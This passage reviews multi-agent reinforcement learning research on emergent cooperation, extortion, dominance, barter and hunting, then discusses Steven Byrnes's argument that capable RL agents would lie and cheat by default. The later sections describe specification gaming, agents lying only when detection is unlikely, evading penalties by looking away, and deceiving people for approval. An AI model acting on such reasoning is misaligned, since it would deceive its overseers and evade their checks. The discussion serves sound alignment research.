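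Asking for help was harder to produce, because with social meta-learning alone the model was slow to learn that questions were useful. The researchers therefore first trained it on conversations in which they had replaced some of its wrong answers with useful questions, written with access to the solution. On problems with missing information, the resulting model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification as it had been before training.

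The question stage deliberately teaches social behaviour through its training data. It is less clear whether the conversations count as deliberate social design. Cook and colleagues chose them to make models learn from others, but a company that only wanted its model to solve more problems could choose them too, since they make problems that would otherwise be too hard usable for training. The model also had some ability to learn from a partner before RL, acquired from human text, and could solve most of the problems that a user revealed gradually. RL on solitary problems barely improved this ability, while RL with a partner who knew the answer improved it more.

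It is less certain that the model learned anything about partners as such. In the programming tasks, only the teacher received the output of automatic tests, which it put into words. A model that has learned to use such comments might do just as well with the raw test output and no teacher. Training one model on each kind of feedback and testing both with human users would help show whether models learn something specific to other agents or just learn to use any informative text.

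## Cooperation, trade and dominance among self-interested agents

When a novice learns by watching an expert, the expert loses nothing. Cooperation and trade are harder to learn because each side may do better by taking what the other gives and offering nothing in return. Whether a selfish learner comes to cooperate or trade despite this depends on how its partner responds and how much weight the learner gives to later rewards.

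### What a selfish learner does in a prisoner's dilemma

Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one agent's points, and the other agent is scored by the same rules.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p, and its partner cooperates with probability q whatever the agent does. If the agent cooperates, it scores 3q on average. If it defects, it scores 5q + (1 − q), which is 1 + 4q. Its expected score is therefore

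J = 3pq + (1 − p)(1 + 4q)

and the effect of a small increase in p is

dJ/dp = −(1 + q)

This slope is negative for every q, so a policy-gradient method always makes the agent less likely to cooperate. A more cooperative partner speeds this up, since the slope is −1 against a partner that always defects and −2 against one that always cooperates. Two independent learners that start by choosing at random therefore both drift towards defection, and each ends up with 1 point per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

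Now suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation and then copying the agent's previous move. Steady cooperation earns the agent 3 points every round. A single defection earns 5, but the partner defects in the next round, and the agent scores 0 when it goes back to cooperating. After that both cooperate again, so only two rounds differ. Steady cooperation is at least as good when

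3 + 3γ ≥ 5 + 0γ

which means that γ must be at least 2/3. Defecting for ever earns 5 points once and 1 point per round afterwards, and it beats steady cooperation only if γ is below one half. The single defection is therefore the greater temptation.

The direction of learning changes too. If an agent weights all rounds almost equally and still cooperates with a fixed probability p, tit-for-tat copies its moves one round later, so q equals p and the average score becomes 1 + 3p − p². The slope is now 3 − 2p, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the agent learns to cooperate even though it is as selfish as before and the payoffs are the same.

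Developers often set γ to 0.99, far above the threshold, so the missing condition is usually a partner that responds to how the agent treats it. A developer could program such a partner, but that would be design effort. The harder test is whether learning agents come to respond to each other without being programmed to, which first requires an agent to keep track of what its partner is like.

### Keeping track of a partner

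Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested whether an agent learns to represent its partner's abilities when nothing in its design requires it to. They used Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and earn the same reward for every soup they deliver. The two jobs are putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup.

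The partner followed a fixed policy. Partners differed in how many steps they had to wait between actions, from one to nine, and a partner could be quick at one job and slow at the other. The agent could tell its partner which job to do at any moment, but it had no direct information about the partner's speed. The researchers trained the agent, an ordinary recurrent network with 128 memory units, using a standard algorithm and no auxiliary loss for predicting the partner.

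They then tested the agent with different partners, some of them faster or slower than any it had met, although two of the five test speeds had occurred in training. The agent made more soup than both an agent without memory and one that had trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

The researchers tested what the agent had stored by training probes, simple linear classifiers that predict the partner's speed from the agent's memory, using 46 partners in five kitchens. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than classifiers trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the agent spent time with its partner.

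The probes did much worse on agents that had trained with varied partners but could not assign jobs. Their memories contained less about the partner's speed than those of agents that had only ever worked with one partner. An agent that assigns jobs gains a good deal from knowing that its partner acts every second step when preparing ingredients but every eighth when serving, because the right job makes the partner four times as active. An agent that cannot assign jobs has less use for this knowledge, so reward does less to make the network store it.

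The agents could also revise their estimates. Halfway through a 600-step episode in one experiment, the researchers swapped a partner that was fast with ingredients for one that was fast at serving. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved the new partner mostly to serving.

In another experiment the agent could sense only its own position, the direction it faced, what it was carrying and what was in its own square. Its partners prepared onions, and some acted randomly more often than others. Agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The agents trained with varied partners must have inferred a partner's competence from its effects on their own work.

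This is good evidence that strategic dealing can begin without a special module or objective, but the skill is modest. The agent represents how fast two jobs get done, which it could also do if two machines of unknown speed were doing them. The results do not show that it represents what a partner wants or believes. The cooks also share a reward, so neither can gain by cheating the other and the prisoner's dilemma does not arise.

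Mon-Williams and colleagues gave the agent varied partners and the power to assign jobs because they expected both to make partner models useful, so both count as deliberate design in their project. A company whose scheduling robot works with many different employees would create the same two conditions even if it had no interest in social behaviour. The researchers also gave small rewards for useful steps, such as putting onions in the pot, during the first third of training, but these rewards were unrelated to the partner.

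### Cooperation between agents that adapt to each other

When agents' interests conflict, researchers have often obtained cooperation by building in assumptions about how the other agent learns, as in LOLA. Other methods divide agents into fast learners and slow learners that shape the fast ones. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested whether ordinary training against varied enough opponents could produce cooperation without either approach.

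The agents played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point per round and mutual defection earned 0. If only one player defected, the defector gained 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. Each learning agent faced another learning agent in half of its games and a fixed opponent in the other half. The fixed opponent had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learning agent received no label identifying which kind of opponent it had, but its network could remember the whole game.

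The agents ended up cooperating under two different learning algorithms. The researchers then removed one condition at a time. In one version, they told the agent at the start of each game either which probabilities its fixed opponent used or that its opponent was another learner. In another, they removed the fixed opponents altogether. Both changes led to mutual defection.

To explain why more information about the opponent destroyed cooperation, the researchers trained the agents in stages. An agent trained only against fixed opponents learned to recognise each one from its moves and switch to the best reply during the game. This is in-context learning, in which the network adapts through its memory while its connections stay the same.

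The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the old one. William Press and Freeman Dyson described this kind of extortion in 2012. The extorter plays so that its victim does best by cooperating, while the extorter keeps most of the benefit.

For example, suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after a round in which both players cooperated, 1/2 if only the extorter cooperated, 7/26 if only the victim did, and 0 if neither did. A victim that always defects ends up with 1 point per round. A victim that always cooperates averages about 1.91, while the extorter averages about 3.73. So a victim that adapts to its opponent will learn to cooperate, even though the extorter gains more from it.

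Finally, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a game and then, as training reinforced the change, from one game to the next. In the full experiment, these steps happen at the same time. Playing against fixed opponents rewards agents for adapting, adapting exposes them to pressure, and mutual pressure leads to cooperation. An agent that already knows who its opponent is has no need to adapt during the game, so its opponent cannot influence it. Selfish learning then leads back to defection, as it does against a partner with a fixed q.

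The effect was not equally reliable for both algorithms. With the standard one, pairs of extorters began to cooperate, but some later fell back into defection, depending on the random starting point. The other algorithm, which the researchers devised themselves, was steadier. It trains a network to predict the moves, observations and rewards in a game, then shifts the agent's own predicted moves towards those that promise more reward:

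π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) × exp(βQ(h, a))

Here h is the game so far, p(a | h) is the network's predicted probability that the agent will make move a, and Q is the future reward it estimates by simulating the next 15 rounds. The researchers set β to 0.01, so each shift is small. If the network gives two moves equal probability and estimates that one will earn 10 points more, that move's probability rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent. The network then trains on the new games, and the process repeats over 30 phases.

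Weis and colleagues set out to produce cooperation, but they put no reward for it into the game. A developer who wanted a robust game-playing program could easily train it on varied, unlabelled opponents. The experiment is therefore one of the better counterexamples to the claim that social behaviour requires deliberate design, at least for strategic interaction. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could work in foundation models, which already adapt in context and have been trained on varied behaviour.

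The game's fixed length is a reason for caution about larger models. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it. Then neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. The researchers write that 100 rounds are enough to approximate an endless game for the small networks they used. A much larger network might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end, in which case greater ability would reduce cooperation. An uncertain ending, which many real relationships have, would avoid this problem.

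The agents' cooperation also depended on the opponent. During training, they mostly defected against fixed opponents that they identified as not reciprocating. They cooperated with opponents that could punish defection and exploited those that could not, so the experiment does not support the idea that concern for others comes with social skill.

### Pecking orders from a simple conflict

In some conflicts, the stable outcome is for one side to give way. Rachum and colleagues studied dominance with the game of Chicken, in which each player chooses "hawk" or "dove". When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk scores 5 and the dove loses 2. Two doves score nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each.

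Suppose an opponent plays hawk with probability h. Playing hawk against it earns 5 − 15h on average, and playing dove earns −2h. Hawk is therefore better when h is below 5/13, or about 38 per cent, and dove is better above that. This makes small differences between the agents grow. If one agent happens to play hawk 45 per cent of the time, its opponent does better by playing dove. As the opponent yields more often, the first agent does better by playing hawk, until one always attacks and the other always yields, though either agent could have become the attacker.

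Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations of six agents, each agent with its own network. In every episode the agents met in random pairs and played one round, and each agent observed only its opponent's ID number. The algorithm was standard, and the agents' only reward was their points.

The populations settled into 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, and the rest ranked all six agents in a line. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible patterns of dominance, and only 720 rank the agents in a line. If each pair had settled its conflict by chance, about 2 per cent of the populations would have formed a line, so what happens in one pair must affect the others. This is probably because each agent uses one network for all its opponents, so learning to attack one makes it somewhat more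 aggressive towards the rest.

Dominance depended on recognising individuals, because an agent that cannot tell its opponents apart has to treat them all alike. The more often the researchers replaced the opponent's identifying number with a random one, the smaller the difference between hawks and doves within each pair became.

The hierarchies could also survive a change of members. The researchers put two agents from a trained population together with four untrained ones, which took over the numbers of the missing agents. The relationships among the four newcomers alone matched the old hierarchy with a median fidelity of 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The two experienced agents kept attacking the newcomers whose numbers they used to dominate and yielding to the others. A newcomer attacked by both probably became more submissive in general, and so took roughly the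 same rank as its predecessor.

This dominance hierarchy requires very little of each agent. An agent identifies an opponent only by a number it associates with certain rewards, and it needs no concept of rank or of other agents' intentions. It also needs no separate motive to enforce the hierarchy. A subordinate that tries playing hawk loses 10 points because its superior is already playing hawk, and the superior does so only because hawk has earned it the most reward so far.

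The researchers deliberately chose Chicken because it was the simplest game they could find that produces dominance. But a developer could create the same conflict by accident. For example, two delivery robots that meet at a narrow door are playing something close to Chicken if going first saves time and a collision damages both. If the robots can recognise each other and keep learning, one may learn to give way every time.

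### What barter required

Trade requires more of the agents, since both must have something to offer and must find a way to exchange it. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had to discover how to trade, whereas the traders in economic models usually know how from the start.

The game Fruit Market has two kinds of player. An Apple Farmer standing on a ripe apple tree picks two apples at once, but on a banana tree it has only a 5 per cent chance per step of picking anything. It earns 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and tastes. An Apple Farmer that swaps one apple for one banana can therefore earn 8 points instead of 1, and its partner gains as much.

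Each agent learned only from its own reward, over about 800 million steps. The agents learned to trade. When the researchers made one fruit scarcer or more plentiful, the agents' behaviour mostly changed as economic theory predicts. On some maps, prices came to differ between regions.

Some agents also became merchants. On one map with walls, a middle region lay between one rich in apples and one rich in bananas. With plenty of trees in the middle, none of the eight agents based there bought the fruit it was good at growing. When Johanson and colleagues cut the number of trees there to a quarter, five of the eight bought some of that fruit and sold more of it than they had grown. These five also earned more than the others with the same skills. The researchers had designed the maps to produce different prices, but had not rewarded agents for carrying goods between regions.

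Johanson and colleagues had to build a lot of structure into the game to get their agents to trade at all. The game gives players 18 ready-made offers, such as one apple for two bananas. When two players within four tiles of each other make compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit automatically, so neither can take fruit without giving any in return. The researchers also tried simpler and more flexible mechanisms, including ones in which players drop fruit or hand it over, but the agents did not learn to trade rationally with these. One difficulty with handing fruit over is that the first player to give risks getting nothing back, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

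The researchers also chose the roles to encourage trade. Trade could benefit everyone just as much in a game where all agents have the same abilities and get bored of eating one fruit. In the researchers' experience, though, agents learn to gather both fruits for themselves much more easily than they learn to produce a surplus of one and trade it.

The most surprising requirement for trade was a hunger penalty. A player that has not eaten for 30 steps loses 1 point per step until it eats. When the researchers removed this penalty, the agents made virtually no exchanges and their total reward fell, even though trained agents had avoided the penalty almost entirely.

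Johanson and colleagues considered two explanations for why agents might not learn to trade. One is that an agent that has learned that eating brings reward eats its fruit immediately, so it has nothing to offer if it tries to trade. The other is that Apple Farmers may spend their time on bananas, which they pick slowly but find more rewarding, and so never have apples to sell. Hunger makes both problems less likely, because an Apple Farmer that carries a few spare apples as insurance can discover trade by chance.

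To separate the explanations, the researchers removed hunger again and prevented farmers from picking the fruit they were bad at. Trade then appeared, but later than it did with hunger, and the agents at first ate almost everything they picked. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

Fruit Market therefore supports the broad claim more than the other experiments do. Trade was very profitable from the first step, but agents of this size learned to trade only after researchers had built a market for them and given them a reason to carry stock. A developer might add the hunger penalty just to make a simulation realistic, but the offers and the automatic exchange plainly exist for trade.

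### Hunting together and sharing the reward

Experiments on hunting raise the question of whether agents need a common reward to coordinate. An early example is *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), which studied dilemmas that play out over many steps. In its game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are close. Some wolves learned to find each other first and then hunt as a pair. Others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. The researchers did not specify either method, but they deliberately built a bonus for hunting together into the reward.

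In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended on whether the seekers could see any hiders. Hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, and hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach. This is an autocurriculum of the kind Leibo and colleagues describe. Members of a team shared one reward, so their interests could not conflict. The researchers made the teams compete mainly to produce complex tool use.

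*Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022) reports that predators coordinate robustly when rewarded individually, and less well when they share rewards. With sharing, some predators left the work to others, and adding more predators soon stopped helping. Sharing was also not a Nash equilibrium, so a predator could do better by changing its behaviour while the others kept theirs the same.

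For example, suppose a prey is worth 12 points and an extra hunter raises the chance of catching it by 10 percentage points. The extra hunter adds 1.2 points on average but loses 0.5 points for the effort of joining the chase. If two hunters split the prey equally, the extra hunter's share of the added 1.2 points is 0.6, so joining is just worthwhile. If three split it, that share is 0.4, so the extra hunter does better by staying behind and collecting a third of whatever the others catch.

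By contrast, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021) reports that pursuers with a mutual reward caught their prey significantly more often than pursuers rewarded only for their own catches. The difference was greatest when the pursuers were no faster than the prey and so could not catch it by chasing it in a straight line. Pursuers with the mutual reward maintained their performance even at half the prey's speed.

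The form of the reward may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2021 experiment, each pursuer received the team's whole reward, not a fraction of it. In the example above, the extra hunter would then gain the full 1.2 points, however large the group, and would always join. The difficulty of the chase also matters. If every hunter can do well by running at the prey, several selfish hunters will often block its escape without trying to. A slow hunter may have to drive the prey towards another hunter, and it has no reason to do that if only the hunter that makes the catch gets a reward.

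It is also debatable whether selfish hunters cooperate at all. A reviewer of *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* found it hard to see how "collaboration" or "cooperation" could apply without a shared reward, but suggested that merely catching prey faster and more often as a group might be a more limited form of cooperation. The behaviour counts as strategic dealing if the hunters adjust to one another, regardless of who gets the reward. To test this, researchers could replace one hunter with a moving obstacle and see whether the others behave differently.

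In these hunting experiments, researchers put several predators around one prey to study coordination. But the same situation might arise if someone used several drones to catch one intruder just to finish sooner, and rewarding each drone for its own catches would be an ordinary choice.

Selfish learning does worse when useful work brings no direct reward to the agent doing it. In the game Clean Up, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river some distance away. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) compared several training methods in groups of five agents. Independent agents with a purely selfish reward did worst, and agents whose rewards also depended on one another's did best. Groups that cleaned more waste earned more (correlation 0.88). A curiosity reward helped the selfish agents slightly, and a reward for influencing others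 helped no more than curiosity.

In a second game, Harvest, apples are available from the start and grow back only if the agents leave enough of them. The gap between selfish agents and those with shared rewards was small in Harvest. An agent that leaves some apples can eat from the same patch later, whereas an agent that cleans the river in the first game has to leave the apples to the others while it works.

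The study was small, and Xiang and colleagues call their results preliminary. The agents trained for at most a million steps, compared with about 800 million in Fruit Market. Selfish agents might do better with more training, but more training alone would not remove their incentive to let others clean.

### Whether the experimenters chose the answer

A defender of the broad claim can object that social behaviour was rewarded in all these games because researchers had picked games in which it would be. Apple Farmers prefer bananas, the cook can give its partner orders, and Wolfpack has a bonus for hunting together. On this view, researchers have only moved the design effort from the reward function to the rules of the game.

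Johanson and colleagues offer some support for this. They imagine putting 100 capable agents, all able to talk to one another, into a realistic simulated world, and they doubt that being together would be enough to set off a burst of innovation. They think the agents would also need incentives, which depend on the details of that world.

But the results were less automatic than the objection suggests. In Fruit Market, trade was worth just as much with or without the hunger penalty, but agents discovered it only with the penalty. In Google's prisoner's dilemma, agents gained the same amount from mutual cooperation in every version, but all except one ended in defection. The benefits of social behaviour are therefore not enough to produce it, and the experiments are informative because they show what else the agents needed.

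The usual reply to the objection is that the world is itself a game that rewards social behaviour. People have different skills and tastes, deal with the same partners repeatedly and compete for the same space. Johanson and colleagues cite a story from 1958 about everything that goes into a pencil, including cedar from California, graphite from Sri Lanka, and the work of loggers, miners and sailors. These people need not care about pencils or know of one another, since prices give each of them a reason to do their part. A developer who trains a system to make money in such an economy does not add social incentives, because the economy already contains them.

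This reply is convincing for strategic dealing and group patterns, provided training takes place in something like that world, but much reinforcement learning does not. For example, a model that practises mathematics alone, with a program checking its answers, gets no reward for dealing well with anyone, even if it will later work among millions of people.

Even a faithful copy of the world would reward defection as well as cooperation. An agent would deal with regular suppliers, who can stop delivering if it cheats them, but also with strangers it will never meet again and people who cannot retaliate. With the suppliers, a selfish agent is in the position of a player facing tit-for-tat. With the others, the partner's behaviour does not depend on the agent's own, and the slope of −(1 + q) still points towards defection.

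## Concern for others as distinct from social skill

An agent that treats its regular suppliers fairly and cheats strangers has social skill, but it need not care about either group. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) that RL tends to produce agents like this unless developers find a way to make others' welfare matter to them.

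### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes is writing about AI that could found a company and run it for years, or invent a new field of science. His argument has five steps.

1. Random actions would almost never achieve such things, so something must explain how the AI finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI can imitate skilled humans, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them.
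3. RL and planning algorithms search in this way. Their inventors designed them to find actions that maximise an objective by any available means.
4. Such a search avoids harming people only if the harm lowers its score.
5. Evolution gave humans social instincts that temper their pursuit of other goals, but nobody knows how to give an RL agent an equivalent.

He concludes that a very capable RL agent would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its goals. He makes an exception for models that get their abilities by imitating humans, because the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless.

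Byrnes thinks a kind-sounding objective does not solve the problem. If an agent's goal is to make a human happy, a powerful enough search may find that drugging the person by force is the surest way to achieve it. He does not object to ruthless search in programs that play chess or design computer chips, where it has little opportunity to hurt anyone.

Byrnes cites the experience of people who built RL agents in the 2010s and a 2020 DeepMind article on "specification gaming", in which agents meet an objective as written but not as intended. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Such cases show that RL exploits badly written objectives. They are weaker evidence about how an agent would treat people, since the agent controlling the boat had no representation of people. Byrnes also accepts that nobody has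 direct evidence about superintelligence either way.

The third step combines two kinds of search, one by the RL algorithm and one by the trained agent. The algorithm searches for a policy that earns a high reward, but that policy may be a set of habits that involves no search. The artificial fish of McGraw and colleagues kept approaching familiar companions after training, when this no longer brought them any reward. Byrnes's argument applies best to agents that also plan, by imagining the results of their actions and choosing the result they prefer. If a planning agent's preferences leave people out, it will consider harmful plans along with harmless ones. Running a company probably requires planning, so this limitation matters less for the systems Byrnes worries about than for the small networks in most experiments.

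### Social instincts and Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks the human brain also runs a form of RL, so he has to explain why most people are not ruthless. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with random connections and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genes specify. It supplies the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes places the social instincts there too.

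It is hard to see how genes could specify a social reward. They can make pain unpleasant because pain signals reach the brain along known nerves. But the thought "my friend is unhappy" is a pattern in the cortex that each person forms through learning, so genes cannot encode in advance what it will look like. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem.

His proposed solution is a small circuit, centred on the hypothalamus, that produces rewards according to how other people seem to feel. What he calls Sympathy Reward makes a friend's happiness feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. Approval Reward depends on how friends and admired people seem to feel about the person receiving it. The effect can reverse for enemies, so that their suffering feels good. These instincts therefore lead to spite as well as compassion, so an AI with an exact copy of them would not always be kind.

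Byrnes's *Social drives 2* describes how Approval Reward makes credit pleasant and blame unpleasant, which leads people to help one another but also to flatter, hide problems and compete for credit. Approval Reward also leads people to follow the norms of those they admire. Byrnes's example is that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

People can get the reward without an audience. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans can get a little of it by putting on a pair and imagining the friends' reaction. Byrnes identifies this feeling with pride, and he would not be surprised if some people attended to it 10,000 times a day. He thinks this is why most people follow norms when nobody is watching.

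A commenter objected that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms but not why they began to punish others for breaking them, since punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign of honesty. Byrnes replied that anger first arises for ordinary reasons, as when two sisters want different dinners and their parents will buy only one. People then learn that anger at someone usually means disapproval of what that person did, so getting angry with a liar can impress someone who values honesty. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a broader theory, in which people have psychological mechanisms for learning norms, following them and punishing violations. If that theory is right, Approval Reward may be only part of the explanation.

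Byrnes's circuit is speculative. He says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not identified the groups of neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. But his argument about RL needs only the weaker assumption that some of the human reward function is inborn and social. The experiments on infant monkeys and voles support this for attachment in other mammals.

### Why rewarding good behaviour may not produce concern

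In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes doubts the obvious remedy of rewarding an agent for treating people well. He argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function can penalise only the lies it detects.

Suppose a lie gains an agent 2 points and a detected lie loses it 10. If the chance of detection is d, a lie is worth

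2 − 10d

on average, so lying pays whenever d is below 20 per cent. If the developer raises the penalty to 100, lying still pays whenever d is below 2 per cent. A larger penalty leaves fewer opportunities to lie profitably, but some remain as long as the agent can find situations where detection is unlikely enough.

The agent also has to recognise when a lie would go undetected. If the developer catches half of all lies and the agent cannot predict which half, it loses 3 points per lie on average and learns not to lie. A more capable agent may learn to predict which lies will be caught, and will then lie only when it is safe. A larger model could therefore be less honest than a smaller one with the same reward function, which is a reason to doubt that scale alone would produce concern for others.

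Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends on an agent's actions and their effects but not on what the agent is thinking. He says almost all reward functions in the RL literature are of this kind, with curiosity as an exception. Human social rewards differ because a thought can trigger them, which he compares to fear of spiders. If the brain penalised only the sight of a spider, a person could avoid the penalty by closing their eyes. People stay uneasy with their eyes closed because the penalty also applies when they believe a spider is near. Similarly, a friend's suffering is painful even when the friend is far away. An RL agent that loses reward only when its camera shows someone suffering could learn to point the camera elsewhere.

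An agent could also come to value good behaviour for its own sake, even though its reward depends on detection. Byrnes considers a developer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. He expects the robot to want people to notice it following rules, rather than to take pride in following them. But he accepts that what an agent learns to want can differ from what its reward function favours. People avoid addictive drugs that their brains would find highly rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. An agent might likewise develop a concern for others that its reward function did not specify.

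Byrnes thinks that an agent would not learn concern for others, or would soon unlearn it. This is plausible if kindness often reduces the agent's reward, since training would then discourage it. If kindness barely reduces the agent's reward during training, there is much less pressure to remove it, and it might persist in situations where it requires a larger sacrifice. Experiments could test Byrnes's prediction.

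He does not present Approval Reward as a ready solution either. Researchers do not know how to program it, and he thinks RL agents will lack it unless developers deliberately put it in. Even then, an AI would not grow up at human speed, with a human body, among humans. It might also win approval by deceiving people. Approval works fairly well among humans partly because they find it hard to fool one another for long, but a much more capable agent might do so easily.

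### Whether agents could learn to care

Some critics think that humans have far fewer social instincts than Byrnes supposes. They think people learn most of their social behaviour because of general drives such as curiosity and empowerment, the drive to gain more control over one's future. Friends and high status give a person more control, so a child who wants control learns to seek both. Revenge doesn't need its own instinct either, because it results when an angry person makes plans. If the critics are right, a large RL agent with a few general drives could learn much of human social behaviour by living among people.

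Byrnes replies that people who seek revenge rarely do so because they have worked out that it pays, and that some pursue it at the cost of everything else they want. He also points out that sociopaths, autistic people and others differ widely in their social drives, although people in all these groups can be intelligent and competent. This suggests that general learning ability does not determine how much a person cares about others. Curiosity need not lead an agent to people either, because the agent could satisfy it by running an endlessly complicated mathematical pattern internally. In the experiment by Fernando and colleagues, curious agents developed no lasting preference for each other, which is consistent with this.

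A defender of the general-drives view agreed that empathy has some inborn basis and that an AI driven only by curiosity and empowerment would be unsafe, which narrows the disagreement. This objection is therefore a good reason to expect social skill and status-seeking to emerge without design, but it gives little reason to expect concern for others.

Other critics put more weight on the presence of other agents during training. Byrnes argues that AlphaZero would not have learned kindness from playing against a variety of opponents. The critics reply that this is because one side's gain in Go is the other's loss, and that in a game where both can gain, an agent would learn what others want and find ways for everyone to succeed. Byrnes answers that predicting what others will do is different from accommodating their preferences, and that an agent has no reason to accommodate them unless they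 can retaliate. He gives the example of a brewer, who feeds yeast and keeps it at the right temperature. The arrangement suits both, but the brewer need not feel any kindness towards the yeast. Weis and colleagues found that their agents exploited opponents that could not punish them, which supports Byrnes's point about retaliation.

Another version of this objection is that decisions are hard in a complicated world, and asking what the community would approve of may be an easy way to choose well. An agent might therefore learn to care about approval as a rule of thumb. But as with a general liking for company, the rule loses its advantage if a larger model can easily judge exceptions.

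### Culture as a source of motives

Heyes has also proposed that humans inherit some mental abilities, which she calls "cognitive gadgets", through culture. A critic of Byrnes applies the idea to kindness. Infants may learn that hidden objects still exist by living among adults who take this for granted, without any reward for learning it. If children absorb kindness in the same way, an AI that grew up in a kind culture might absorb it too.

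Byrnes doubts the example, because newborn chicks behave as if hidden objects still exist without ever having met another animal. His main reply is that kindness cannot be an unquestioned assumption, because people in every culture know they could be mean or dishonest, so something has to make them prefer not to be. He also thinks people imitate because they want to. Someone who sees a friend take an apple from a cabinet may look there later because they already wanted an apple. A teenager who takes up skateboarding because popular classmates do it has acquired a new desire, but only because they already admired those classmates.

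This reply leaves a large role for culture. Admiration may be inborn, but it doesn't determine whether the admired people value honesty, skateboarding or cruelty. The critic suggests culture might also shape a person's drives early in life, and Byrnes's examples don't rule this out. But a culture can pass on its values only to a learner that already responds to other people. An RL agent that gets no reward from approval could learn a culture's rules in detail and use them only to predict what people will do.

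A more radical view is that long-term planning comes from culture. Most teenagers choose a university because it is the normal next step, not because they have compared possible futures. Someone may order a cake a week ahead because they have learned from others to do this. The cake arrives too late for ordinary reward learning to connect it easily with the order. On this view, people look like planners because habits that achieve goals have survived and spread through culture, and people adopt them because they want approval. A clever animal without social rewards would be good at moving around and feeding itself but would never learn to plan in general.

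If an agent needs social motives before it can learn to plan, it might be impossible to produce Byrnes's ruthless planner from a solitary RL agent. Byrnes partly agrees about humans. He thinks that an 18-year-old who starts on the long path to becoming a doctor is usually moved by the immediate pleasure of doing something others admire. But this doesn't show that machines need social motives to plan. AlphaZero searches many moves ahead without culture or approval, although it does so in a game with fixed rules. Planning in an open-ended world may be different, but AlphaZero makes it hard to argue that planning as such requires sociality.

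### Evolving a reward for cooperation

Byrnes accepts that developers could give RL agents social instincts by evolving them in groups, as evolution did with animals, but he doesn't expect this to happen. Evolving a reward function means repeating the whole training process many times, which is very expensive, and programmers can write a reward function themselves. He also warns that the agents might develop social instincts only towards one another. People care about some animals but keep others in factory farms, so he thinks nobody can say in advance how the agents would regard humans.

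Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested a small version of this approach at DeepMind. They used the apple-picking games Clean Up, which requires cleaning, and Harvest, which requires restraint. Fifty agents learned by RL while evolution changed part of their reward. An agent's total reward was

r = apples and penalties + u(f)

where f lists how much reward each of the five players in the game has recently received, and u is a tiny neural network with two hidden units. The list gave less weight to older rewards, so that an apple counted half as much after about 27 steps. The network could make other players' success pleasant, unpleasant or irrelevant to the agent. The researchers did not choose which. They let the networks mutate and copied those that did best.

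Agents without the extra reward network had a total score of zero in Clean Up because none of them cleaned. In the first version with reward networks, each agent had its own network and met random partners. These agents did no better in Clean Up and only moderately better in Harvest. Their reward networks tended to evolve to favour selfish behaviour.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that one agent's cleaning produces ten extra apples, which five players share equally, and that the cleaner misses three apples it could have picked. The cleaner gains two apples and loses three, so cleaning leaves it one apple worse off, while the group as a whole gains seven. If evolution copies the agents that collect the most apples, it will remove any reward network that makes an agent clean.

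One of the two solutions Wang and colleagues found to this problem was to group agents by how cooperative they had recently been. In the example, five cleaners together get seven apples each, while five agents that never clean get none, so evolution now favours cleaning. Grouping had no effect without the reward networks, so the agents needed both.

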